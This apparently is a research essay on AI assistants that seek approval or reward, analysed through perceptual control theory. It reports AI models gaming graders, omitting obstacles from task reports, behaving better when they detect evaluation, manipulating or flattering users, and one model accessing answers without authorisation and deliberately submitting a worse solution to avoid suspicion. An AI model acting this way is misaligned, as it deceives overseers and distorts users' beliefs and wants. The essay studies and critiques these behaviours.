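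Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Late in the training run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time, although it had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 early in the run and about 68 late in the run.

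Telling the model about the grader alone would not have distinguished the two candidates. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers used a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders. It learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leaders favoured obeying the law, and adopted the style. A model whose goal is to serve its users could likewise follow the grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them. Making the authorities' preferences conflict removes that explanation.

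The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. For a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

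A model may already have strong tendencies about honesty, which makes it an unusual thing to measure. The researchers had first used the method on choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's average preference for the grader's side grew during training, though the increase varied by task. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and European law, its preference between them changed little. So training had not simply made the model more willing to act on whatever it read.

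This is better evidence against mere habit than the earlier studies provide. A model that had only learned to break promises, or to use double quotation marks, should have continued when given documents describing a grader with different tastes. The documents described what the authorities wanted but deliberately included no examples of models obeying them, so the model couldn't have just copied one. It must have had some representation of the grader that affected its behavior.

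This is still not control in Powers's sense. The model acted on a belief about what would score well, but it never saw its score fall and then corrected for the drop. It was like someone who sets the heating by the forecast without checking the thermometer. To complete the test, the researchers would have to show the model its score while it worked, lower the score in an unexpected way and see whether the model restored it.

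Teaching the model beliefs through documents adds uncertainty to the results. Early in the run, both sets of documents made the model keep its promise much more often than it had before reading any. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made it more prominent, whichever side favoured it. On some tasks the models seldom recalled the new facts, and the researchers can't rule out that an unnoticed difference made one set of documents more persuasive. The results cover coding tasks with an automatic grader. A chat assistant might respond to signs of a user's satisfaction in the same way, but the researchers didn't test that.

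vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model, by comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The effect did not appear. This was one person's project during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it does count against assuming that all reinforcement learning of this kind makes models seek reward. The effect probably depends on how the developer trains the model.

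### Why variety in training might matter

The variety of training tasks is one proposed explanation for such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training selects for reasoning about reward and when it selects for behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. In the model, more varied training favours reasoning about reward.

A rough calculation shows how training on many sorts of task can favour predicting what the grader wants over learning a separate habit for each. Suppose each sort of task has its own habit that works only there, and the model starts out trying the right habit in a tenth of its answers. In one answer in a thousand, it predicts what the grader wants, which works on every sort of task. Over 100,000 answers, it practises this prediction 100 times. With one sort of task, it practises the habit 10,000 times, so the habit wins easily.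 With 1,000 sorts of task, it practises each habit only 10 times, so predicting what the grader wants has the advantage.

The two are level at 100 kinds of task. If the model began by thinking about the grader a tenth as often, they would be level at 1,000. *Physics of RL* reports a similar boundary, close to a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. The figures of 100 and 1,000 assume that habits don't carry over between tasks, but in practice many do. Honestly trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, so varied training should strengthen it too.

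Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Apollo Research tested the framework on several training set-ups. The prediction is about which traits spread, so it doesn't establish whether a particular assistant seeks reward.

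### Obstacles missing from the report

Evidence from released models is less controlled but more realistic. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which carry out long tasks and then report on them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the company's safety findings that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, this happened in two tests, where a typical obstacle was a missing file. However, the models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so their conduct hadn't worsened in every respect.

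An assistant can keep the user satisfied for the moment by not mentioning a missing file or by hiding an error message. We would therefore expect these omissions from an assistant that protects its approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section entitled "Blocker Deception".

Brevity could also explain why the models leave out obstacles. OpenAI advertises that both models get better results with fewer output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes. A model that has learned to be brief will leave things out, and some of them will be obstacles. If brevity is the only cause, the model should omit good and bad news of equal importance about equally often, whereas an assistant that protects approval should mostly omit the bad news.

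Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This result fits either explanation, because the instructions could have interrupted a habit or indicated that the reader would be happier with a frank account. A test that could distinguish the two would keep the instructions the same and change only whether the reader could discover the missing file herself.

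Tests like these depend on the model not treating them as tests. Mowshowitz also relays that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated, and he expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. A model that controls its evaluators' approval has a reason to behave well whenever it notices them, which would make it look like a model that serves its users. The researchers who studied o3 taught beliefs through documents partly for this reason. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt, one model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

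### Blocking the usual means

Williams and colleagues came close to the decisive test when they tried to stop the manipulation their training had produced. They mixed in ordinary safety training and had another model remove harmful answers from the training data. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Approval recovered by a new route, as it should if something controls it. Because the model was still training on ratings, this shows that the training run controlled approval. It doesn't show whether the model would have found the subtler route with its weights fixed.

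*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 finished models without training them further. Each model held 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user with particular weaknesses. A hidden instruction gave the tested model an objective. GPT-4o scored each conversation for 15 manipulative tactics on a scale from 0 to 10.

Two blunt tactics, denying plain facts and doubling down on a falsehood, never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, but obfuscation and attempts to undermine the user's point of view averaged between 2 and 3 points. Yue and colleagues suggest that ordinary approval training punishes the blunt tactics and that models use covert ones instead. This substitution is unconfirmed because the study has no measurements from before the punishment, and the models may have used the covert tactics just as much when the blunt ones were available. Another weakness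 is that GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, although people also scored 1,680 of them. Because hidden instructions supplied the objectives, the results provide little evidence about whether the models wanted approval for its own sake.

Tasks with automatic checks provide the best hints that trained models look for another way to reach a goal when one is blocked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a task with hidden tests that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model couldn't read the tests, so it put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about them. However, it may have practised the same trick in training, in which case this would be a habit rather than a search for a new method.

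In another case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately handed in a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only pushed its score upwards would have submitted the perfect solution. Mythos gave up some of its score, which suggests that it was keeping a person's impression of its work near a particular value. A single incident can't show how often models do this.

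Researchers can also interfere with what happens inside a model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 has internal activity that represents its grader, even when it writes nothing about grading. When the researchers pushed against that activity, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. A habit that made no use of the grader should have continued unchanged. But the interference might also lower reward by damaging the model's work in general, so the useful comparison is with an equally strong push against activity unrelated to grading.

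## Changing what the person wants

The researchers who tested trained models could compare the result with a goal fixed beforehand, such as a correct answer or a confirmed booking. But a person's goals can change, so an assistant can remove her error by changing what she wants (her reference) as well as by changing what she perceives.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than urging her to change her diet. Alice then keeps eating badly and ends up truly satisfied. This differs from the false message about the backup because Alice knows what she is eating, and her reference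 has moved to fit what she gets.

An assistant can't set her references directly, because they come from her own higher control loops, so it has to change something that those loops respond to. (Reorganization can also change references, but an assistant that keeps error low would seldom set it off.)

### Two ways to close one gap

Suppose a man moves to a new city, where he has no evenings out with friends and wants ten a month. His assistant suggests clubs and helps him write invitations, so the number of evenings he gets, p, moves towards the number he wants, r, at rate k. He also gets used to staying in, partly because the assistant is pleasant company, so r moves towards p at rate λ:

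rate of change of p = k(r − p)

rate of change of r = λ(p − r)

This model is only an illustration and comes from no published source. If the first line is multiplied by λ and the second by k, the two right-hand sides cancel, so the sum λp + kr always keeps its starting value. Once p and r have settled they are equal, and their common value must be

(λp₀ + kr₀)/(λ + k)

where p₀ and r₀ are the starting values, here 0 and 10. The error shrinks at the combined rate λ + k.

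| k (per month) | λ (per month) | Evenings he gets and wants in the end | Error after one month | Share of the gap closed by wanting less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.09 | 3.33 | 9% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 75% |

In the end neither man feels any error, so we can't tell from their satisfaction which of them has a social life. A survey after one month would be misleading, because the man who is giving up his goal is already almost content, while the other still wants three more evenings than he has. If an assistant's behaviour can affect λ, training on early ratings would favour the assistant that makes people want less.

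A high λ isn't always bad. If the man worked nights and could never manage ten evenings, wanting fewer would spare him lasting disappointment. The equations don't distinguish this from resignation. In the equations, his wants can also move only towards what he gets, although people often want more of something once they have had a little.

### Reasons, habits, deference and manipulation

The way the reference changes matters as well as the size of the change. The assistant might tell the man that late nights are ruining his sleep. If he checks this against his own records and decides on fewer evenings, he has lowered the reference to serve a higher goal, such as being rested for work. This is persuasion by reasons, and an observer can test for it, because the man should want more evenings again if he learns that the claim about sleep was false.

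Habituation gives him no such reason to withdraw. He has one quiet month, then another, and never decides anything. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. The paper also mentions Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desire through habit, so habituation isn't bad in itself.

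He might instead ask the assistant how many evenings a man of his age ought to want, and adopt the answer, which hands the judgement to the assistant. People also hand judgements to doctors, often sensibly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that a doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of her understanding of her own health. The medical profession addresses the risk this creates with ethical training and rules about patient autonomy. The paper treats deference as harmful only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit the person's values. It also matters whether he could take the judgement back if he began to doubt the answers.

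Manipulation changes the man's reference by means that would stop working if he understood them. The assistant might invent a reason, or raise the subject whenever he is tired and easily discouraged. Powers's definition of control suggests also checking whether the assistant would act to bring the number he wants back down if he began to want more evenings again. If it would do nothing, it has only influenced his wants.

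These distinctions are rough, and good teaching falls on both sides of several of them. A beginner on the violin can't hear that she is playing flat, so she can't judge her teacher's reasons for wanting a purer sound. She learns to want it through trust and repetition. But the teacher could explain the whole method at the first lesson and it would still work, and after a few years the pupil can judge the sound for herself and may reject the teacher's taste. An assistant that corrects every essay but never helps the student tell a good one from a bad one leaves the student dependent on its judgement, even if the essays improve.

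In therapy, changing a reference may be the treatment. A perfectionist who can't bear a single mistake needs help lowering her standards rather than meeting them. She may resist this at first, yet accept the attempt because she has a higher goal of being less miserable. Refusing to influence someone can also do harm. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

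A companion app is harder to judge, because it can pass the test of disclosure. The user knows that she is talking to software, and nobody has told her anything false. She may find its company easier and gradually want less of anyone else's. The evidence for this is suggestive. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users. People who felt more distress at separation from the AI also had stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, especially if their model had been more relationship-seeking. But someone who already wanted an AI companion would probably mind the separation more. Demand was also higher after repeated exposure than after a single session, though the researchers hadn't assigned people at random to one session or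 many. Sharma and colleagues note that the experiment found no discernible long-term benefit to psychological and social health.

To judge whether the companion app has captured its user, it helps to compare her use of it with her other goals. If she wanted to practice conversation before meeting people, she can check whether she is meeting them. If she wanted company and has decided the app provides enough of it, an outsider who calls this capture needs a reason to prefer her earlier wishes to her present ones.

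### Whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues state this difficulty formally. The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). The system takes an action, the state of the world changes with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Their dynamic reward MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. A problem is normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

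In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. As a believer, he would always want to see them, even if he were to stop believing. The natural Bob scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a believer, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time of each showing, three showings total +100, and every later one adds another 100. Carroll and colleagues calculate that influencing Bob is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

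They compare eight standards for whose judgement should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | How the standard can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It pays to turn Bob into a believer |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves the person pleased |
| The person's at the start | The person can't change their mind, or gets a wish they come to hate |
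| The person's as it would have developed without the system | The system can't help the person develop any better than that |
| Each moment's, if wants develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do little or nothing |
| Each moment's, planning only one step ahead | The system is less capable, and quick forms of influence still pay |
| That of one version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
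| Every possible version's | Often only doing nothing is acceptable |

Relying on the earlier self doesn't always protect the person, even though a system that ignores later wants seems to gain nothing by changing them. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet he hates it, and scores every further step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

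Relying on the later self's judgement gives the system the most freedom. In Bob's case a single showing is enough, because he is already a believer by the time he judges it. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on approval resembles this standard, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. They compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the standard that uses the person's judgement at each moment. They acknowledge that both comparisons depend on simplifications.

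Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem. Planning only one or two steps ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob but not the incentive to use clickbait, which raises the score immediately and loses the user's trust later. Planning further ahead takes that lost trust into account but makes slow conversions worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this last point for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. A system that adds up each moment's scores will cause the switch if it plans far enough ahead and the average score afterward is higher than the best available without switching.

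The last standard in the table is their own proposal. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, the only acceptable policy is doing nothing. They suggest that when this happens, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

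The mathematics can't determine which changes are improvements. If a coach got a man who hated exercise to take it up and he came to love it, the same numbers could describe him and Bob, but most people would judge the two cases differently. The examples are also tiny, and the analysis assumes that the system knows exactly how people's wants will change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people help one another without a settled theory of whose wants count.

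### Limits on how far wants may move

Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes the test of pleasing every version of the person, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often welcome, and propose to limit how an assistant changes someone. They describe preferences in four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values, which resemble the upper levels of Powers's hierarchy. Under their proposal, the assistant pursues an estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

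- It shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by helping someone earn more for his family through work that keeps him away from them.
- Looking back at the end, the person shouldn't wish that things had gone in some other way that was readily available.
- Her preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no assistant or a human tutor.
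- The factual beliefs behind her preferences shouldn't become less accurate.
- The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Letting Bob judge the change in hindsight wouldn't protect him, because by then he believes the conspiracy theories and approves. The constraint on factual beliefs would protect him if the theories are false. Neither would necessarily protect the man in the new city, who may have no false beliefs and no regrets.

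He would have to rely on the limit on movement. If, without the assistant, he would have kept wanting ten evenings, his wants end up 0.91 evenings from that baseline when λ is 0.1, and 7.5 when λ is 3. A limit of one evening would allow the first change and rule out the second. Kanwal and Tran say this limits the speed of change, but their formula restricts the distance from the baseline at each step, however slowly the person got there. They also cap the sum of these distances over time. A small permanent change is counted again every month, so with λ at 0.1 the sum would reach a cap of 10 after about a year.

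Kanwal and Tran admit that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone's existing wants come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving the person alone may itself be harmful. They don't specify how to measure distances between preferences, how much movement to tolerate or how to estimate well-being, and they report no experiments. Their proposal is useful because it makes these decisions visible, but a developer would still have to make them.

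### One and a half million conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or the ACS Research Group, looked for such changes in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

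Anthropic illustrates the three with someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead her about which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to put pay and titles above the creative work she really cares about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out her actual motives, and she might send it unchanged.

These categories correspond roughly to the perception, reference and output of a control loop. Sharma and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is only an illustration.

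| What the conversation could distort | Part of the loop | Rate of severe potential | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Perception | About 1 in 1,300 | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgements | Reference | About 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude |
| Actions | Output | About 1 in 6,000 | The user leaves many decisions to Claude, in several parts of life |

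The rates are for potential, meaning conversations that could distort something, because a transcript seldom reveals what a person truly values. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

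One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a loose standard, since it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a human's "severe", so the rates are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact figures.

Users mostly asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, what to do next or what to write to a partner, and they seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily ceding their judgement, with Claude complying. Severe signs of dependence appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200. The potential for distortion was higher where these signs were stronger.

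The comparison with a control loop is weakest for values. The most common item in the values category was a judgement of somebody's character, and Sharma and colleagues say that such judgements can belong under beliefs instead. A user who accepts that her partner is "toxic" may see him differently while her standards for a partner stay the same. PCT also suggests why delegating actions is often harmless. People vary their actions freely to get what they want, so it hardly matters who words a request for a refund. It matters more who words a message to a partner, because the sender may also want to sound like herself.

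Signs of later regret fit this reading. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had taken distorted actions in about 0.018% of conversations. Typically, a user had sent a message drafted by Claude to a romantic interest or relative, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Actual distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Those users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs that had led them to do it.

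The researchers detected no case in which someone's values had really been distorted, but they warn that this doesn't prove there were none. The two-rate model shows why. The researchers looked for expressions of regret or resentment, which can reveal that someone overrode a person's reference, but only while some error remains. If her wants have moved all the way to fit what she gets, there is no error left and she has no regret or resentment to express.

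### Ratings before and after the regret

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions each got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. The share was well below average when the transcript contained signs that values or actions had actually been distorted, but it was still above average when the user had adopted false beliefs.

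The drop for values and actions partly results from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. The high ratings for adopted false beliefs don't have this weakness and are what one would expect from a changed perception that leaves no error. However, people who rate conversations aren't typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

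In the same data, the potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was gradual. More vulnerable people may have started giving feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide. Complaints about plain mistakes may also have declined as models made fewer of them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

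High ratings would matter most if training on them shaped a model's behaviour, so the researchers also tested a preference model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or confirm a doubtful belief, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of candidates, which imitates increasingly strong training. A preference model that favoured disempowering answers would have selected them more often as the sets grew.

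The share hardly changed in either direction. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such conversations nor corrected for it. This is reassuring about this preference model, but it is weaker evidence about training directly on thumbs-up. The model that classified the answers also sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

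### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments with a suitable comparison can show what a person would have wanted without the assistant, which transcripts can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. For half of them, the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Afterwards, these people rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

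The other half talked to a model instructed to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Because there was no neutral assistant for comparison, the experiment shows that a supportive assistant and a disapproving one leave people with different opinions, but not how far either moved them from their original opinion. The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes the same live experiment and adds one with written scenarios, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the added experiment, whether people thought the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to their judgements.

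The flattery was fairly realistic. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of an online forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases on average.

In PCT terms, this is better evidence of a changed perception than of a changed reference. A participant who comes to think she behaved well has no error left for an apology to correct, even if her standards have not changed.

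Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the reference in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The neutral assistant offered several perspectives without taking sides, which makes it a fairer comparison than a disapproving one.

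People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who had used the flattering assistant instead of the neutral one. Users of the flattering assistant felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

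In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one. After one conversation, they found no sign that the flattering assistant made participants place more blame on the person they had argued with or consider that person's perspective less. This also hints that the disapproving model contributed to the differences in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, although the two teams didn't measure quite the same things.

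A raised reference would explain the lower satisfaction better. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people, so what they got from friends doesn't seem to have changed much. If three weeks of effortless understanding had raised how much understanding people expected, the same conversation with a friend would fall further short. Ibrahim and colleagues offer much the same explanation, but they didn't ask how much understanding people wanted. The difference in satisfaction was also small and came from a measure they had registered in advance as exploratory. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of such studies, adds that controlled trials isolate causes but are somewhat less realistic. In this one, the researchers chose which assistant each person used and how often.

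Many people might still choose the flattering assistant. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked briefly to all three kinds of assistant without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. If it does raise what they expect from other people, their ratings of it are unlikely to reflect that downside, because the new error appears when they talk to a friend.

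## How users and developers push back

People who see no gap between what they want and what they get from a flattering assistant have no reason to resist it. Others notice the flattery and can change how they use the assistant or pressure the company behind it. The company can also step in for its own reasons.

### Countercontrol

Skinner called the ways people resist control "countercontrol". In 1953 he wrote that anyone who undertakes to control others is "likely to be countercontrolled by all of them" (quoted in Psychology Today's *Countercontrol Could Be the Reason You're Stressed*, 2026). *Countercontrol* (Spencer, King and colleagues, 2022) explains that Skinner's idea covers both open aggression and passive resistance, such as ignoring a request. In both cases, the person is trying to escape unpleasant conditions that the controller has imposed. A pupil who shouts at the teacher and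 one who stares out of the window would both count.

PCT has a narrower account of countercontrol, in which the controlled person finds out what the controller wants and acts on that. Tim Carey, who wrote his PhD on the subject, says in the Psychology Today article that controllers make countercontrol possible by having goals. IAPCT's *Education*, a page by an association of PCT researchers, describes a class in which pupils earned tokens for good behaviour. Some saved their tokens and used them to pay classmates to annoy the teacher.

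Suppose the teacher wants a quiet room, and a boy wants the lesson to stop. He pays a classmate one token to drop a pile of books, and the teacher breaks off to deal with the noise. The boy has used her control of the noise to stop the lesson. The equation for the radiator's contribution also applies to the teacher, so a stricter teacher reacts more strongly and is easier to steer. If the noise rises by 10 units, a teacher with a gain of 50 supplies 9.8 units of correction, while one with a gain of 1 supplies 5.

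Carey adds that controllers can thwart countercontrol by changing their goals. According to the equation, a small change wouldn't be enough, because the reaction to a given disturbance doesn't depend on the reference. A teacher who settled for a slightly noisier room would still react to the books. She would have to stop controlling the noise, for example by deciding that finishing the lesson matters more. The boy's tokens would then get him no reaction, unless he found something else she minded.

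In *Countercontrol*, Carey and Bourbon (2005) surveyed 1,046 primary school pupils in Australia and New Zealand, and 70 teachers. About 10% of the pupils said they often engaged in countercontrol. The answers varied with the pupils' gender and satisfaction with school, but not with anything the researchers measured about the teachers. Because the pupils reported their own behaviour, the survey can't show how often they actually steered a teacher.

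### What a user would have to know

To countercontrol an assistant, a user has to know what condition the assistant or its developer acts to restore, and be able to disturb that condition. People are bad at inferring goals from actions, as the videos of knotted rubber bands showed, but a user can start from developers' public statements that they train on approval.

Within a conversation, users can show displeasure and see whether the answer changes. This works well for getting a shorter answer but badly for getting an honest opinion, because the assistant may simply agree with them. They may do better to hide what they hope to hear, so that an assistant that seeks approval can't tailor its opinion to please them.

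A user would find it much harder to influence the training run, because she would have to know which ratings the developer uses and persuade many people to rate the same way. The developer's goals are easier to guess, since almost any company wants to keep its customers and its reputation. But one person's complaint seldom threatens either, so she would usually need to act with others.

### What users do about flattery

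In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people describe and deal with sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, often at the expense of accuracy. They collected 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025.

Many users spotted sycophancy from the praise that opened each answer. Others used methods that resemble the test for the controlled variable. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, deliberately proposed some bad ideas and found that it supported them all. If praise stays the same when ideas get worse, it doesn't depend on their quality. Other users pretended to be someone else, asked the same question in different words, or compared the answer with those of Claude or Gemini.

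Comparing versions from memory is less reliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o was objective in April 2025 and became too agreeable after May, but OpenAI released its overly flattering update in late April and withdrew it within days. The user may have been remembering the version from earlier in April.

About 8% of the discussion concerned custom prompts and instructions for reducing sycophancy. Some users told the assistant to challenge their reasoning. Others tried to avoid hinting at the answer they expected. One said that if you tell ChatGPT you felt ill after eating a banana and ask whether bananas are an allergen, it will scare you into never eating bananas again. The user recommended asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead. That question gets a more balanced answer but leaves out the symptom, which matters if the person has an allergy.

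Asking for criticism can also backfire, because an assistant that seeks approval may find fault with everything once told that criticism is welcome. Users can check for this by submitting both good and bad work and seeing whether the comments differ. Noshin and colleagues report what people said they did, but didn't test whether those methods worked.

Some users skipped over the compliments, which saved time but didn't supply any objections the assistant had left out. Others moved to a competitor, including one who was pleased when Grok called an offensive joke rude. A few stopped using AI for anything personal. Leaving is the response most likely to affect the developer, because the company loses a customer. A private instruction not to flatter leaves the default unchanged and may even reduce the pressure on the developer, since the users who mind flattery most no longer have to put up with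 it.

The study can't show how many users push back. Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more technical than the general public, and someone who never noticed the flattery wouldn't post about it. The 73 search terms included "conversation", "press" and "political", which must have brought in many unrelated posts. The researchers counted words to get their percentages, which they describe as estimates.

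### People who want the approval

About 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy, and about 9.5% expressed serious concerns. Some users said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. One user compared it to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

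Mary Powers, who contributed to the email discussion in which William Powers defined control, had doubts about Rogers's idea. She pointed out in *Social Control* that he had to practise it for only 50 minutes at a time, and said she had left a counselling centre convinced that more was going on. An assistant can be supportive at any hour, which answers her first point but not her second.

Users who want comfort may get what they came for from an assistant's approval, and then they have no reason to push back. The approval becomes a problem when they also treat it as information. One user was sure a project would succeed because ChatGPT had praised it. After learning about the flattery, the user lost all motivation and gave up the project.

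A user who relies on an assistant's encouragement has a reason not to test it. If she offers it a bad idea and it approves, its praise for her good ideas is worth less to her too. People with little other support have the most to lose from such a test, so the users who push back may often be those who need the assistant least.

Noshin and colleagues suggest that how agreeable an assistant is should depend on the context. They would accept some validation when little is at stake, but want the assistant to put the risks first when a question concerns health. They also want it to point out when a request conflicts with preferences the user has stated before.

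### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early view was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

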